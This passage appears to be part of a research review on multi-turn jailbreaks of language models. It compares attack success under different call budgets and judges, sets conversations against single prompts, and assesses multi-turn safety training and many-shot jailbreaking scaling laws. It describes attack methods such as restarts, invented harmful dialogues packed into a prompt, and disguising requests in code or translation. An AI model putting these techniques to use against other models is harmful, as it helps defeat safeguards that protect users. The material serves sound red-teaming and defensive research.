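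The larger budget allowed 50 calls to the target and let attacks designed to work from several plans do so. The smaller one allowed ten calls, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5. Each attack's own judge decides what counts as a success in the first two columns, while three judges have to agree in the last two.

| Attack | Own judge, 50 calls | Own judge, 10 calls | Three judges, 50 calls | Three judges, 10 calls |
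|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| FITD | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |

Measured by each attack's own judge, the success rates of Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker fell by 20 to 35 percentage points on GPT-5, while those of Crescendo and FITD barely changed. The first three attacks also had the largest drops on GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models.

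The three attacks that did worse with the smaller budget are the ones that use extra calls to backtrack or restart. The smaller budget cut ActorBreaker from five actors to one and X-Teaming from ten strategies to one. Chain of Attack keeps retrying and backtracking until it succeeds or runs out of calls.

The smaller budget of ten calls could also end an X-Teaming conversation before its last planned message. The attack moves to the next turn only when a reply scores higher than every earlier one, so a single strategy with five turns and three retries at each could take 20 calls. Even 50 calls cover ten full strategies only if none of them needs a retry.

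ActorBreaker comes closest to a plain comparison of one conversation with five. Its success rate rose from 15% to 35% on GPT-5 and from 31% to 65% on GPT-4o. If every request were equally hard, the rates after five conversations would have been 56% and 84%. The measured rates grew more slowly, as the earlier formulas predict when some requests are much harder than others.

### Why Crescendo's success rate stayed flat

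Zhang and colleagues take Crescendo's stable results as a sign that it searches efficiently. But their version of Crescendo, unlike the original, could not restart at either budget. The larger budget only raised its retries per turn from three to ten. FITD could not restart at either budget either. With the larger budget, it drew up three paths instead of one, then merged them into a single conversation.

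Crescendo may also have left most of its 50 calls unused. In this implementation, it retries only when the judge gives a reply the lowest of five harmfulness scores. If the model answers vaguely or generally, the attack moves on, and the conversation can end after five calls. The flat result therefore shows that extra retries after outright refusals add little, but not how much Crescendo gains from restarts, which made a large difference in the original experiments on GPT-4.

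Crescendo's single plan eventually matched X-Teaming's pool of strategies over 15 full runs, so X-Teaming's losses at ten calls are probably mostly due to having fewer conversations, and less to having fewer strategies to choose from. The comparison was a weak test of planned variety, though, because the pool did not vary much. On Llama 3 70B, the average similarity between opening messages from different runs was 0.76 for X-Teaming and 0.78 for Crescendo, where 1 means identical in meaning.

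Two attacks with the same call limit can use different numbers of calls. In a further experiment, the researchers combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rules for retrying and rewording. With a limit of 20 calls and no restarts, the combination beat plain Crescendo on 19 of 21 models (all but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), and its success rate was 16 points higher on average. X-Teaming's stricter rule for moving on triggers more retries, so some of the gain may come from using more of the 20 calls.

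Some calls may also go uncounted. At each turn, Chain of Attack queries the target a second time without the conversation history, for comparison. The published definition of an interaction does not seem to include this extra call, so ten counted interactions could be close to twenty calls. Reporting the average number of calls each attack made, as well as the limit, would remove this uncertainty.

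### When three judges have to agree

For FITD and Chain of Attack, the choice of judge mattered more than the budget. Each came with its own yes-or-no judge, while the other three attacks shared a judge with a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues rescored the replies from the 50-call runs, counting a success only if all three judges agreed. On GPT-5, FITD's success rate fell from 71% to 12% and Chain of Attack's from 81% to 21%, while Crescendo's fell by only five percentage points.

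Conversations are hard to judge because many end between refusal and success. A model may decline the final request after giving useful information earlier, or answer part of it in general terms. The choice of judge can also affect the measured success rate. The judges from FITD and Chain of Attack gave similar success rates for most attacks, but on FITD's conversations, the Chain of Attack judge counted fewer than half as many successes as FITD's judge. The researchers suspect that judges built for a particular attack overfit to it.

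The three-judge figures probably understate what the attacks could do. One mistaken judge is enough to reject a real success. An attack also normally stops once its own judge reports success, so a false positive ends the search early. FITD might have done better than 12% with a stricter judge guiding it. Early stopping can also hide the effect of a larger budget, because the extra calls go unused.

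Even so, the stricter comparison changes which attack looks best. When the attacks use the larger budget and their own judges, Chain of Attack ranks first on GPT-5 and Crescendo last. With ten calls and three judges, X-Teaming ranks first, Crescendo second and FITD last. On the other three targets, Crescendo ranks first.

The conversations in *MultiBreak* follow fixed scripts, so the judge has no influence on the attack, but different judges can still produce different success rates. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, *MultiBreak* reports a first-attempt success rate of 83% when the judge is Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and 27% when it is GPT-4o-mini. For CoSafe, an older set of conversations, Llama Guard gives the lower rate on GPT-4.1-mini, 2% compared with 55% from GPT-4o-mini. Because the difference changes direction, no single correction could convert one judge's results into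 the other's.

Human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard more often than with the GPT judge on the DeepSeek replies they checked (77% against 13%), but less often on replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (78% against 89%). The 77% overstates Llama Guard's reliability, because most of the DeepSeek replies in the sample were harmful. It flagged 60% of the replies that the reviewers considered harmless as harmful.

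### Conversations against single prompts

An ideal test of the effect of context would keep the attacker, judge and number of calls the same and change only whether the target sees the earlier exchanges. No published comparison does all of this.

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports an attack that succeeded on 86% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B with up to five turns, and on 35% with one. But the attack takes another turn only after the previous message has failed, so up to five turns also means up to five tries. If every request were equally hard, five independent tries at 35% each would succeed 88% of the time, and the extra tries alone could explain the whole gain.

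Requests probably differ in difficulty, so context could account for more of the success. If p follows a Beta distribution with a = 0.4, as in the earlier examples, and b is chosen to keep the average at 35%, five independent tries would succeed on only 62% of requests. The remaining 24 points could come from the conversation or from the attacker learning from each failure. An attacker could also learn this way with single prompts, so five separate prompts, each rewritten after the last failure, would have been a better comparison than one.

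In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead converted whole conversations into single prompts, a method known as M2S (multi-turn to single-turn). They started with 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model. Three fixed formats each put all of the tester's messages into one prompt and left out the model's replies.

| Target model | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three formats | Best of the three formats |
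|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues highlight that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points. That figure comes from the last column, where the single-prompt attacker gets three tries and the conversation gets one, and they acknowledge that it is a best case. When each format was used alone, single prompts did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six, averaging 79% compared with 77% for conversations.

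In ten of the twelve comparisons, the original conversation drew replies with the judge's top harm score more often than the single prompt did. On GPT-4o-mini, the original conversations did so 32% of the time, and the single prompts between 16% and 23%. Counting only whether an attack passes a threshold therefore misses some of the harm that conversation adds.

M2S also reuses the results of an earlier search. The testers had wide freedom to try things, and the dataset contains only the conversations that worked. The experiment shows that a finished attack often still works when compressed into one message, but not whether the testers could have written that message without first seeing how a model replied. Some tactics, such as telling the model to continue after a refusal, also needed multiple turns.

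In the one-try comparison in *MultiBreak*, the advantage of conversations over single prompts grew with the number of turns. But the comparison favours conversations, because the benchmark includes only those that succeeded in at least three quarters of the researchers' tests across several models and judges. The researchers compared these with single prompts newly generated by ADV-LLM, a different attack model. Each scripted conversation counts as one attempt, even though the researchers may have rejected many others to find it.

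A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids much of this selection. The researchers had their trained generators turn 50 new requests into conversations. Averaged over three open models, the success rate rose from 10% for the original single prompts to 17% for conversations of two to six turns, but rose no further for conversations of seven to ten turns (16%). Some of the gain may come from the rewording, since the single prompts had not been through an attack model.

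### A closer match in the number of calls

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, although its main aim is to train a stronger attacker. It adjusts several single-turn attacks to use roughly as many calls to the target as one five-turn conversation. PAIR, for example, writes up to five prompts and uses each reply to revise the next, but the target sees each prompt without the earlier exchanges.

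The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests. The last row is for Qwen2.5 3B, a small, untrained model that holds conversations of up to five turns. ActorAttack is another name for ActorBreaker.

| Attack | Format | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | single prompts | 35% | 35% | 3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | single prompts | 71% | 47% | 4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | single prompts | 46% | 34% | 3% |
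| ActorAttack | conversation | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Crescendo | conversation | 64% | 23% | 11% |
| X-Teaming | conversation | 47% | 38% | 36% |
| Untrained 3B attacker | conversation | 45% | 23% | 23% |

On the first two targets, conversational attacks have no clear advantage, and a single-prompt attack has the highest score in the table. On gpt-oss-20b, no single-prompt attack exceeds 4%, while two of the conversational attacks succeed on more than a third of the requests. The gap remains when other judges assess the replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the best single-prompt attack reaches 11% and ActorAttack reaches 43%.

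The attackers differed in strength, which is a serious problem for most of the comparison. ActorAttack and Crescendo used GPT-4o, while PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo used the much weaker Qwen2.5 7B. But the untrained 3B model, which is weaker still, succeeded on 23% of requests against gpt-oss-20b just by holding a conversation, so attacker strength cannot easily explain the whole gap. Differences in the attackers' instructions might explain some of it.

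Training that small attacker raised its success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 23% to 83% within the same five-turn limit. The training ran for 130 steps of 32 practice conversations each, or 4,160 in total. As with the *MultiBreak* scripts, much of the search happened before the test, so a budget counted from the first test message doesn't include it.

Other work finds little benefit from extra turns. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacking model trained to get another AI agent to break its rules. Its peak success rate during training was 73% with a single message and 77% with up to three turns, and in both cases it settled on short messages. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), cited by He and colleagues, argues that when an attack asks for the harmful content directly, extra turns often help about as much as resampling a single prompt.

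### What the earlier turns contribute

Earlier turns can help the attacker write the last message and can also affect how the target answers it. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) isolates the effect on the target by keeping the attacker's later messages fixed and measuring how much of the earlier history can be removed.

He and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind by removing one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations and generating a new reply to the unchanged final message. The attack then failed in 47% of cases. They describe the method as approximate. An attack may still work without either of two exchanges but fail without both, and a conversation with a gap is itself unusual.

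Nearly half of the earlier exchanges therefore seem to matter to the final reply, but this doesn't show that the attack needs a conversation. The last message may refer to an earlier exchange and be unclear without it, but a single prompt could carry the same information. In the M2S experiment, single prompts without the model's earlier replies worked about as often as the conversations, so much of the useful context seems to be in the attacker's own messages.

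Some multi-turn attacks depend on search much more than others. In *MT-JailBench*, cutting the budget from 50 calls to ten lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by about half and X-Teaming's by about a quarter, averaged over the four targets and counting only successes on which all three judges agreed. The full contribution of search is probably larger, because ten calls still leave room for five retries in a five-turn conversation.

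The best evidence that context helps beyond allowing extra tries comes from gpt-oss-20b, where conversations did far better than single prompts when each used about five calls. But single prompts can also succeed against that model if the attacker sends enough of them, as Best-of-N did in the *Fair ASR* comparison. Although the judges and requests differed, that result suggests that conversation mainly reduces the number of calls an attacker needs, and that single prompts can eventually succeed on all but a few of these requests.

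## What multi-turn safety training has been shown to do

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that human testers working over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests. Automated single-turn attacks on the same defences had reported success rates in the single digits. The two kinds of test differed in the number of turns, the kind of attacker and the amount of search, so the extra turns may explain only part of the gap.

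Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause in the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while reading and writing. As a Crescendo conversation went on, those patterns tended to look more like the ones for harmless exchanges than for harmful ones. This would help explain why circuit breaking, which reacts to harmful-looking patterns, does little against such attacks.

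If the conversation hides the harm, an obvious remedy is to train on conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on single-turn examples with fine-tuning on conversations, using a small model that reads both images and text. Before fine-tuning, the model met a strict standard of safety in 13% of held-out conversations. Fine-tuning on single-turn examples raised this to 22%, and fine-tuning on conversations raised it to 42%.

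### Turning attacks into training examples

The simplest method is to run an attack, keep the attacker's messages, replace the harmful replies with safe ones, and train the model to imitate the edited conversations. SafeMTData, an early dataset built this way, contains roughly 1,500 conversations produced with ActorAttack, an attack designed by the same researchers.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used their *X-Teaming* attack to build XGuard-Train, a multi-turn safety training dataset about twenty times as large as the previous one. They started from 10,000 harmful requests. According to the project page, the attack wrote two to five plans for each request and carried them out against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. This produced 30,695 conversations, averaging about five turns. The researchers then fine-tuned two small open models on 14,000 of these conversations, mixed with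 ordinary instruction data.

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer one reply over another instead of imitating a transcript. Their attack, MUSE-A, searches a tree of possible conversations. It counts how often each branch has led to a jailbreak and backtracks to promising points to try new continuations. The counts also show which early turns tend to come before a jailbreak. The defence, MUSE-D, trains on those turns, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet, as well as on the final harmful replies.

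For each training example, the model writes a safer version of its own reply. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(safe) / P_old(safe)) − log(P_new(original) / P_old(original))])

P_old and P_new are the model's probabilities of giving a reply before and during training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the safe reply gains probability relative to the original one. This is a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning.

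In all three datasets the conversations are already finished, so the attacker never reacts to the model in training. Hu and colleagues added a stage in which it does. They first fine-tuned their model on 12,934 conversations between an attacking model and a safe one, keeping only conversations in which every reply was safe. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a "tutor" model scored each reply and wrote the next attacking message in response to it. The reward for a conversation was:

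reward = λ × (lowest turn score) + (1 − λ) × (average turn score)

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term prevents good replies from averaging out a single bad one. The adaptive messages helped only modestly. Without them, the share of test conversations that passed fell from 56% to 51%, while skipping the initial fine-tuning lowered it to 24%.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained both an attacking model and its target. They report in *MTSA* that the target improved significantly on safety benchmarks.

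### Success before and after training

The table gives the main results and the attacker's budget for each. A dash means the figure is not in the paper's main text. "Presumed" marks X-Teaming's default settings where the paper does not confirm that they applied.

| Training and model | Attack | Success before and after | Turns allowed | Retries per turn | Attempts per request | Attack re-run on trained model? |
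|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData, Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack | 79% → 21% | – | – | – | – |
| SafeMTData, Llama 3 8B | X-Teaming | 86% → 92% | 7 | 4 | 10 | yes |
| SafeMTData, Llama 3.1 8B | X-Teaming | 81% → 49% | 7 (presumed) | 4 (presumed) | 10 (presumed) | yes |
| XGuard-Train, Llama 3.1 8B | X-Teaming | 81% → 23% | 7 (presumed) | 4 (presumed) | 10 (presumed) | yes |
| XGuard-Train, Llama 3.1 8B | ActorAttack | 44% → 19% | – | – | – | – |
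| XGuard-Train, Qwen2.5 7B | X-Teaming | 79% → 41% | 7 (presumed) | 4 (presumed) | 10 (presumed) | yes |
| MUSE-D, Llama 3 8B | MUSE-A | 36% → 1.5% | 5 | tree search, size not stated | – | – |
| MUSE-D, Qwen2.5 7B | MUSE-A | 79% → 48% | 5 | tree search, size not stated | – | – |
| SaFeR-Steer, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | SafeMT dialogues | 34% → 21% | 8 | – | – | apparently replayed |

Re-running an attack is a harder test than replaying old conversations, because the attacker can respond to what the trained model says. Rahman and colleagues must have re-run X-Teaming, since they give special settings for some of the runs against trained models. The last row comes from SafeMT, a fixed collection of dialogues that is separate from the similarly named SafeMTData.

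Attack success rates before safety training differ so much between papers that only comparisons within a paper mean much. On GPT-4o, Rahman and colleagues report that ActorAttack succeeds on 84.5% of HarmBench requests, while Yan and colleagues report 19.5%. The two papers used different judging scales, and their attack budgets may well have differed too.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Training tends to protect best against the attack used to generate its data. On Llama 3.1 8B, SafeMTData, which was built with ActorAttack, cut that attack's success rate from 44% to 9%, while XGuard-Train, which was built with X-Teaming, cut it only to 19%. X-Teaming's success rate fell to 49% after training on SafeMTData and to 23% after XGuard-Train. Rahman and colleagues report averages across the two attacks of 20.8% for XGuard-Train and 29.0% for SafeMTData, but a test using ActorAttack alone would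 have favoured SafeMTData.

The same pattern is clearer in Qwen2.5 7B. Training on XGuard-Train halved X-Teaming's success rate but lowered ActorAttack's only from 21% to 18%. Training on SafeMTData lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 21% to 9%, but X-Teaming's only from 79% to 77%.

Some protection carries over to other attacks. Rahman and colleagues report that training Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData lowered Crescendo's success rate from 60% to 12%. However, X-Teaming succeeded slightly more often against the trained model than against the original, and its successful attacks needed fewer plans on average (2.1, compared with 2.7 before training). One reason may be that the researchers had tuned X-Teaming's settings against the trained model. A real attacker could do the same, so this is a fair test of SafeMTData, but it makes the comparison with the original model less clean.

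MUSE-D generalised better to other conversational attacks. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered ActorAttack's success from 14% to 1% and Chain of Attack's from 11% to zero, although neither had supplied any training data. Yan and colleagues also used the same data, which came from attacks on Llama 3 8B, to train two other models:

| Model | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | MUSE-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11% → 0% | 14% → 1% | 36% → 1.5% |
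| Llama 3 70B | 11% → 3% | 13% → 4% | 44.5% → 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% → 16.5% | 57% → 14.5% | 78.5% → 47.5% |

The larger Llama model gained nearly as much as the smaller one. Qwen remained far easier to jailbreak, perhaps because its weaknesses differ from those of the Llama model that supplied the examples. Attacks on Qwen had also succeeded much more often before the training, so this difference may not be the only reason.

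The early-turn examples seem to matter less than the safe replies themselves. Yan and colleagues also trained each model with standard DPO, without the turn-level method. On Llama 3 8B, standard DPO reduced MUSE-A's success rate to 3.5%, and MUSE-D reduced it to 1.5%, a difference of four requests out of 200. MUSE-D had a large advantage only on Qwen against ActorAttack, where the attack's success rate was 14.5% with MUSE-D and 38.5% with standard DPO.

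Training on conversations was less effective against some single-prompt attacks that disguise the request. On Llama 3 8B, MUSE-D reduced the success rate of an attack that hides requests in program code from 27.5% to 26%. It cut the success rate of an attack that translates requests into other languages from 80% to 42.5%, but on Qwen that attack's success rate stayed at 75%. XGuard-Train raised the success rate of one collection of single-turn role-play jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B from 2.3% to 8.3%.

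Multi-turn safety training can also damage a model's other abilities. Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70% to 33% after training on SafeMTData and was 63% after training on XGuard-Train. MUSE-D caused little change on the same test.

### Attackers trained by practice

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model called DialTree. It trained on 500 harmful requests against a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. During training, it branched each conversation into several continuations and learned from which ones succeeded. In the tests, it had one conversation of up to five turns for each request, with no branching.

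DialTree succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across twelve models it had not been trained against. Its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 was 71%, compared with 26% for the best earlier attack in the comparison. X-Teaming, also counted on a single attempt, succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4o. Rahman and colleagues had reported 94% for the same attack and model with ten plans per request.

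The twelve targets were models as their developers released them, and the paper does not describe any of them as trained on one of the multi-turn datasets. The experiment therefore does not show how well training on XGuard-Train or MUSE-D would protect a model against such an attacker. The protection may be weak, since SafeMTData barely affected X-Teaming on two models.

### Survival through turn 8

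Hu and colleagues measured how long a conversation stays safe as well as whether it ends safely. Their survival rate uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical statistics:

survival through turn t = (1 − failures at turn 1 / conversations still safe before it) × … × (1 − failures at turn t / conversations still safe before it)

A conversation that ends early without a failure drops out of the later counts. Conversations of different lengths can then be combined without assuming that the short safe ones would have stayed safe if they had continued.

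On the researchers' own benchmark, multi-turn safety training raised the share of conversations with no failure through turn 8 from 6% to 68% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 13% to 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures imply that the average chance of a first failure at each turn fell from about 30% to 5% for the smaller model and from about 23% to 4% for the larger.

The definition of failure is unusually strict. The judge scores each reply from −3 to 3, and anything below 2 counts as a failure. Under the judge's instructions, a bare refusal scores 0, so a model fails if it safely declines without offering an alternative. The strict threshold does not explain the improvement. Survival through ten turns still rose from 9% to 80% when only scores below 0, which are reserved for harmful replies, counted as failures.

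Results on the independent SafeMT dialogues were less encouraging. They give the 3-billion-parameter model's attack success rate at four dialogue lengths:

| Turns in the dialogue | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 6% | 4.2-fold |
| 4 | 42% | 17% | 2.5-fold |
| 6 | 38% | 18% | 2.2-fold |
| 8 | 34% | 21% | 1.6-fold |

Before training, jailbreak success peaked at four turns and then declined, but after training it kept rising as dialogues got longer, so training helped much less in the longest ones. A developer who tested only two-turn dialogues would greatly overestimate the protection in longer ones.

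Neither result shows what happens when an attacker restarts. After training, 32% of the benchmark conversations with the smaller model still contained at least one unsafe reply. An attacker who tried each request five times could succeed on anywhere from 32% to 86% of them, depending on how the unsafe replies are spread across requests. The rate would be 32% if they always came from the same requests, and 86% if every new conversation about any request had an independent 32% chance of producing one.

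### What happens when the budget grows

Every before-and-after comparison made at a single budget leaves the same uncertainty, since failure curves with different slopes can pass through the same point.

On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, XGuard-Train raised the share of requests that withstood X-Teaming from 21% to 59%. Suppose this was measured with ten conversations per request, and that the untrained model's failure curve had a slope of 0.4. After 1,000 conversations each, about 9% of requests would still hold out if training left the slope unchanged, and about 24% would if training halved it. The published result is consistent with either case, so it doesn't show whether training changed the slope.

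Measuring the slope requires testing each version of the model at two or more budgets. Yan and colleagues plot MUSE-A's success against the number of search iterations, but only for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B without MUSE-D. Rahman and colleagues varied the budget only for Llama 3 8B trained on SafeMTData. They used a small validation set, apparently of 41 requests, since every reported rate is a multiple of 1/41.

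| What varied | Held fixed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plans per request | 7 turns, no retries | 71% with 10 plans, 98% with 40, 98% with 50 |
| Turns per conversation | 10 plans, no retries | 20% with 2 turns, 93% with 8, 88% with 10 |
| Retries per turn | 10 plans, 7 turns | 71% with none, 93% with 1, 98% with 2, 90% with 3 or 4 |

Rahman and colleagues suggest that success dips at ten turns because a longer history dilutes the context. But that dip is only two requests, and the dip after two retries is three requests, so both could be chance. Retries also count towards the turn limit, so a conversation with many retries may end before the attacker reaches the last planned step.

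Each plan is a separate conversation, so the first row is the closest to a curve of success against attempts. Going from 10 to 40 plans reduced the number of requests on which the attack still failed from twelve to one. If all 41 requests had been equally hard, which gives the fastest possible fall, 40 independent attempts would have left 0.3 of a request on average. The measured fall was almost that fast, which suggests that after training on SafeMTData there were few requests, if any, on which this attack had a near-zero chance of success. But without a matching curve for the original model, we can't tell whether training changed the slope.

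The same paper also incidentally reports results at two budgets for two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Its text and its results table give different success rates for X-Teaming. According to a note to the table, the higher figures come from the "full configuration" of 50 plans, 10 turns and 5 retries. The lower ones probably come from the default settings, although the paper does not state this.

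| Training data | Probably 10 plans, 7 turns, 4 retries | 50 plans, 10 turns, 5 retries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction data only | 80.5% | not reported |
| Instruction data and SafeMTData | 49.1% | 93.7% |
| Instruction data and XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 52.2% |

Retries use up turns, so the smaller budget allows at most 70 calls to the target per request and the larger one at most 500. The averages of 20.8% and 29.0% are for the smaller budget, and they rise to 35.6% and 51.3% with the larger one. The published results table lists the untrained model's 80.5% beside the larger-budget figures for the other two models. SafeMTData appears to have weakened the model in that table, probably because the attacker had several times as many calls.

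At first sight, XGuard-Train also produced a flatter curve than SafeMTData. With the larger budget, the share of requests that the model resisted fell from 51% to 6% (a factor of 8) for the SafeMTData model, but only from 77% to 48% (a factor of 1.6) for the XGuard-Train model.

The attack success rate against the XGuard-Train model at the larger budget, 52%, is close to the rate against the SafeMTData model at the smaller budget, 49%. Success against both models could therefore follow the same curve, with an attacker needing about five times as many conversations to reach the same rate against XGuard-Train. In that case, another fivefold increase would raise success against it from 52% to roughly 94%. If its curve is flatter, success would rise much less. The larger budget also allowed longer conversations, so the measured rise does not come from extra attempts alone.

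## Whether safety training changes the slope or only the level

The multi-turn training results don't settle whether training changes the slope, but researchers have measured slopes for other attacks and other kinds of training. Their experiments measure the attack budget in one of three ways: the number of examples of bad behaviour in a single prompt, the number of independent attempts (as in Best-of-N), or the compute used to search for a prompt that works.

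The slope measured for one of these budgets is little help in predicting the slopes for the other two. Extra examples make a single attempt more likely to succeed, whereas extra attempts only make it more likely that at least one succeeds. Training a model to distrust prompts full of examples could flatten the slope for examples but do nothing against Best-of-N, which doesn't use them.

### Examples in one prompt

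Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model that reads several English words with their French translations will usually translate the next English word.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker fills the prompt with an invented dialogue where an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. On Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, the attack failed with 5 of these exchanges and worked consistently with 256.

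To measure the effect precisely, the researchers took harmful replies written in advance and calculated how likely the model was to produce them after n examples. The results followed this law:

−average log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is zero if the model is certain to give the harmful reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets the level, α is the slope, and K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. Because this measure uses probabilities instead of sampled replies, it can detect changes long before the attack starts to work.

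Raising the level alone can still help a lot. If K is zero and training doubles C, the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many examples for the same effect. That is four times as many if α is 0.5 and about a thousand times as many if α is 0.1. That many examples may not fit in the longest prompt the model accepts. Anil and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that an attacker can bring the level back down by combining the examples with another jailbreak. They would prefer a slope close to zero, which would make the number of examples irrelevant.

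They looked for such a change in three kinds of training:

- **Ordinary safety fine-tuning.** They measured the law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on general conversations.
- **Supervised fine-tuning on the attack.** They paired attack prompts of up to ten examples with harmless replies, then tested the model on attacks of up to 30 examples.
- **Reinforcement learning on the attack.** They trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model on attack prompts of up to ten examples, with a second model penalising harmful replies.

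In all three, the level rose, the slope stayed about the same, and K did not shift noticeably. One figure caption describes the level as falling, but the text and the other plots show it rising. Using attack prompts for up to half of the reinforcement learning data made no qualitative difference.

In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and had steeper slopes, so moving to a larger model could undo some of the benefit of a higher level.

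A defence that involved no training did much better against attacks with 205 examples, the only length with reported figures. Adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%.

### A fine-tuned model with a flatter slope

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reached a different conclusion about training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of attacks that end in a safe reply, ordinary conversations and number-prediction tasks. Half of the attacks used made-up speaker labels in the invented dialogue, as an attacker would have to if a service removed the standard labels.

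The table shows the slope before and after fine-tuning when the attack uses made-up labels. Each slope is the change in the logarithm of the unlikelihood measure, averaged per token, each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means that more examples make the harmful reply more likely.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions from the training source | −0.022 | −0.013 |
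| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Insults to the user | −0.013 | +0.005 |

On three of the four sets, extra examples no longer helped the attacker. A higher floor, K, would also make a fitted line look flatter, but it could not make a falling curve flat or rising. So training seems to have changed how the model responds to the examples, at least on these sets.

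The sampled replies also improved. When the attack used the standard labels and the maximum number of examples, the original model gave an acceptable reply to 3% or 4% of the insult prompts, depending on the judge, and the fine-tuned model to at least 97%. For harmful questions from the training source, the share of acceptable replies rose from about 55% to 98%. With made-up labels, the original model already answered at least 99% of the harmful questions acceptably, so success rates would not have shown the change in slope there.

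Anil and colleagues had feared that a model protected in this way might lose its general ability to learn from examples. The fine-tuned Llama did as well as the original on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But in long ordinary conversations, judges preferred the original model's replies.

Ackerman and Panickssery think the slope changed because they included attacks with made-up labels in the training data. A model fine-tuned without those attacks did not generalise beyond its training set.

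The number of examples may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on attacks up to three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 examples for harmful questions and 8 to 65 for insults, then tested on at most 48. Nearly all of their test attacks were therefore no longer than the training attacks, so a flat slope in their tests does not show what happens with longer attacks.

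They estimate that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers to questions from the training source at roughly 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. They say this is four times the model's context limit, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Meta released Llama 3.1 with a limit of about 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit and the prediction could be tested.

Together, the two papers suggest that, for this budget, training can flatten the slope for attacks of the lengths it covers but may leave it unchanged for longer ones.

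### Starting odds and the weight of each example

In-context learning can be described as a kind of inference. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as uncertain about which pattern a text follows, such as dialogues with a safe assistant or dialogues with a harmful one. Each example shifts the odds by Bayes' rule. With two patterns, a simplified version is:

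odds of the harmful pattern after n examples = starting odds × r^n

Here r is the factor by which each example raises the odds. It depends on how much more likely the example is under the harmful pattern and on how efficiently the model learns from examples. Training could lower the starting odds or bring r closer to 1.

Under the Bayesian account, lowering only the starting odds gives little protection, because it adds a fixed number to the examples an attacker needs. If each example doubles the odds, and training makes the starting odds a thousand times lower, ten more examples cancel the improvement. Under the power law, raising the level helps the defender much more, because it multiplies the number of examples needed. The finding that training changed the level but not the slope is therefore more worrying if the Bayesian account is right.

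Arora and colleagues trained small models on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the starting odds of each source. Direct preference optimization, the method behind MUSE-D, also changed the models' predictions within each source, including the one it was meant to favour. The type of training may therefore matter as well as the amount.

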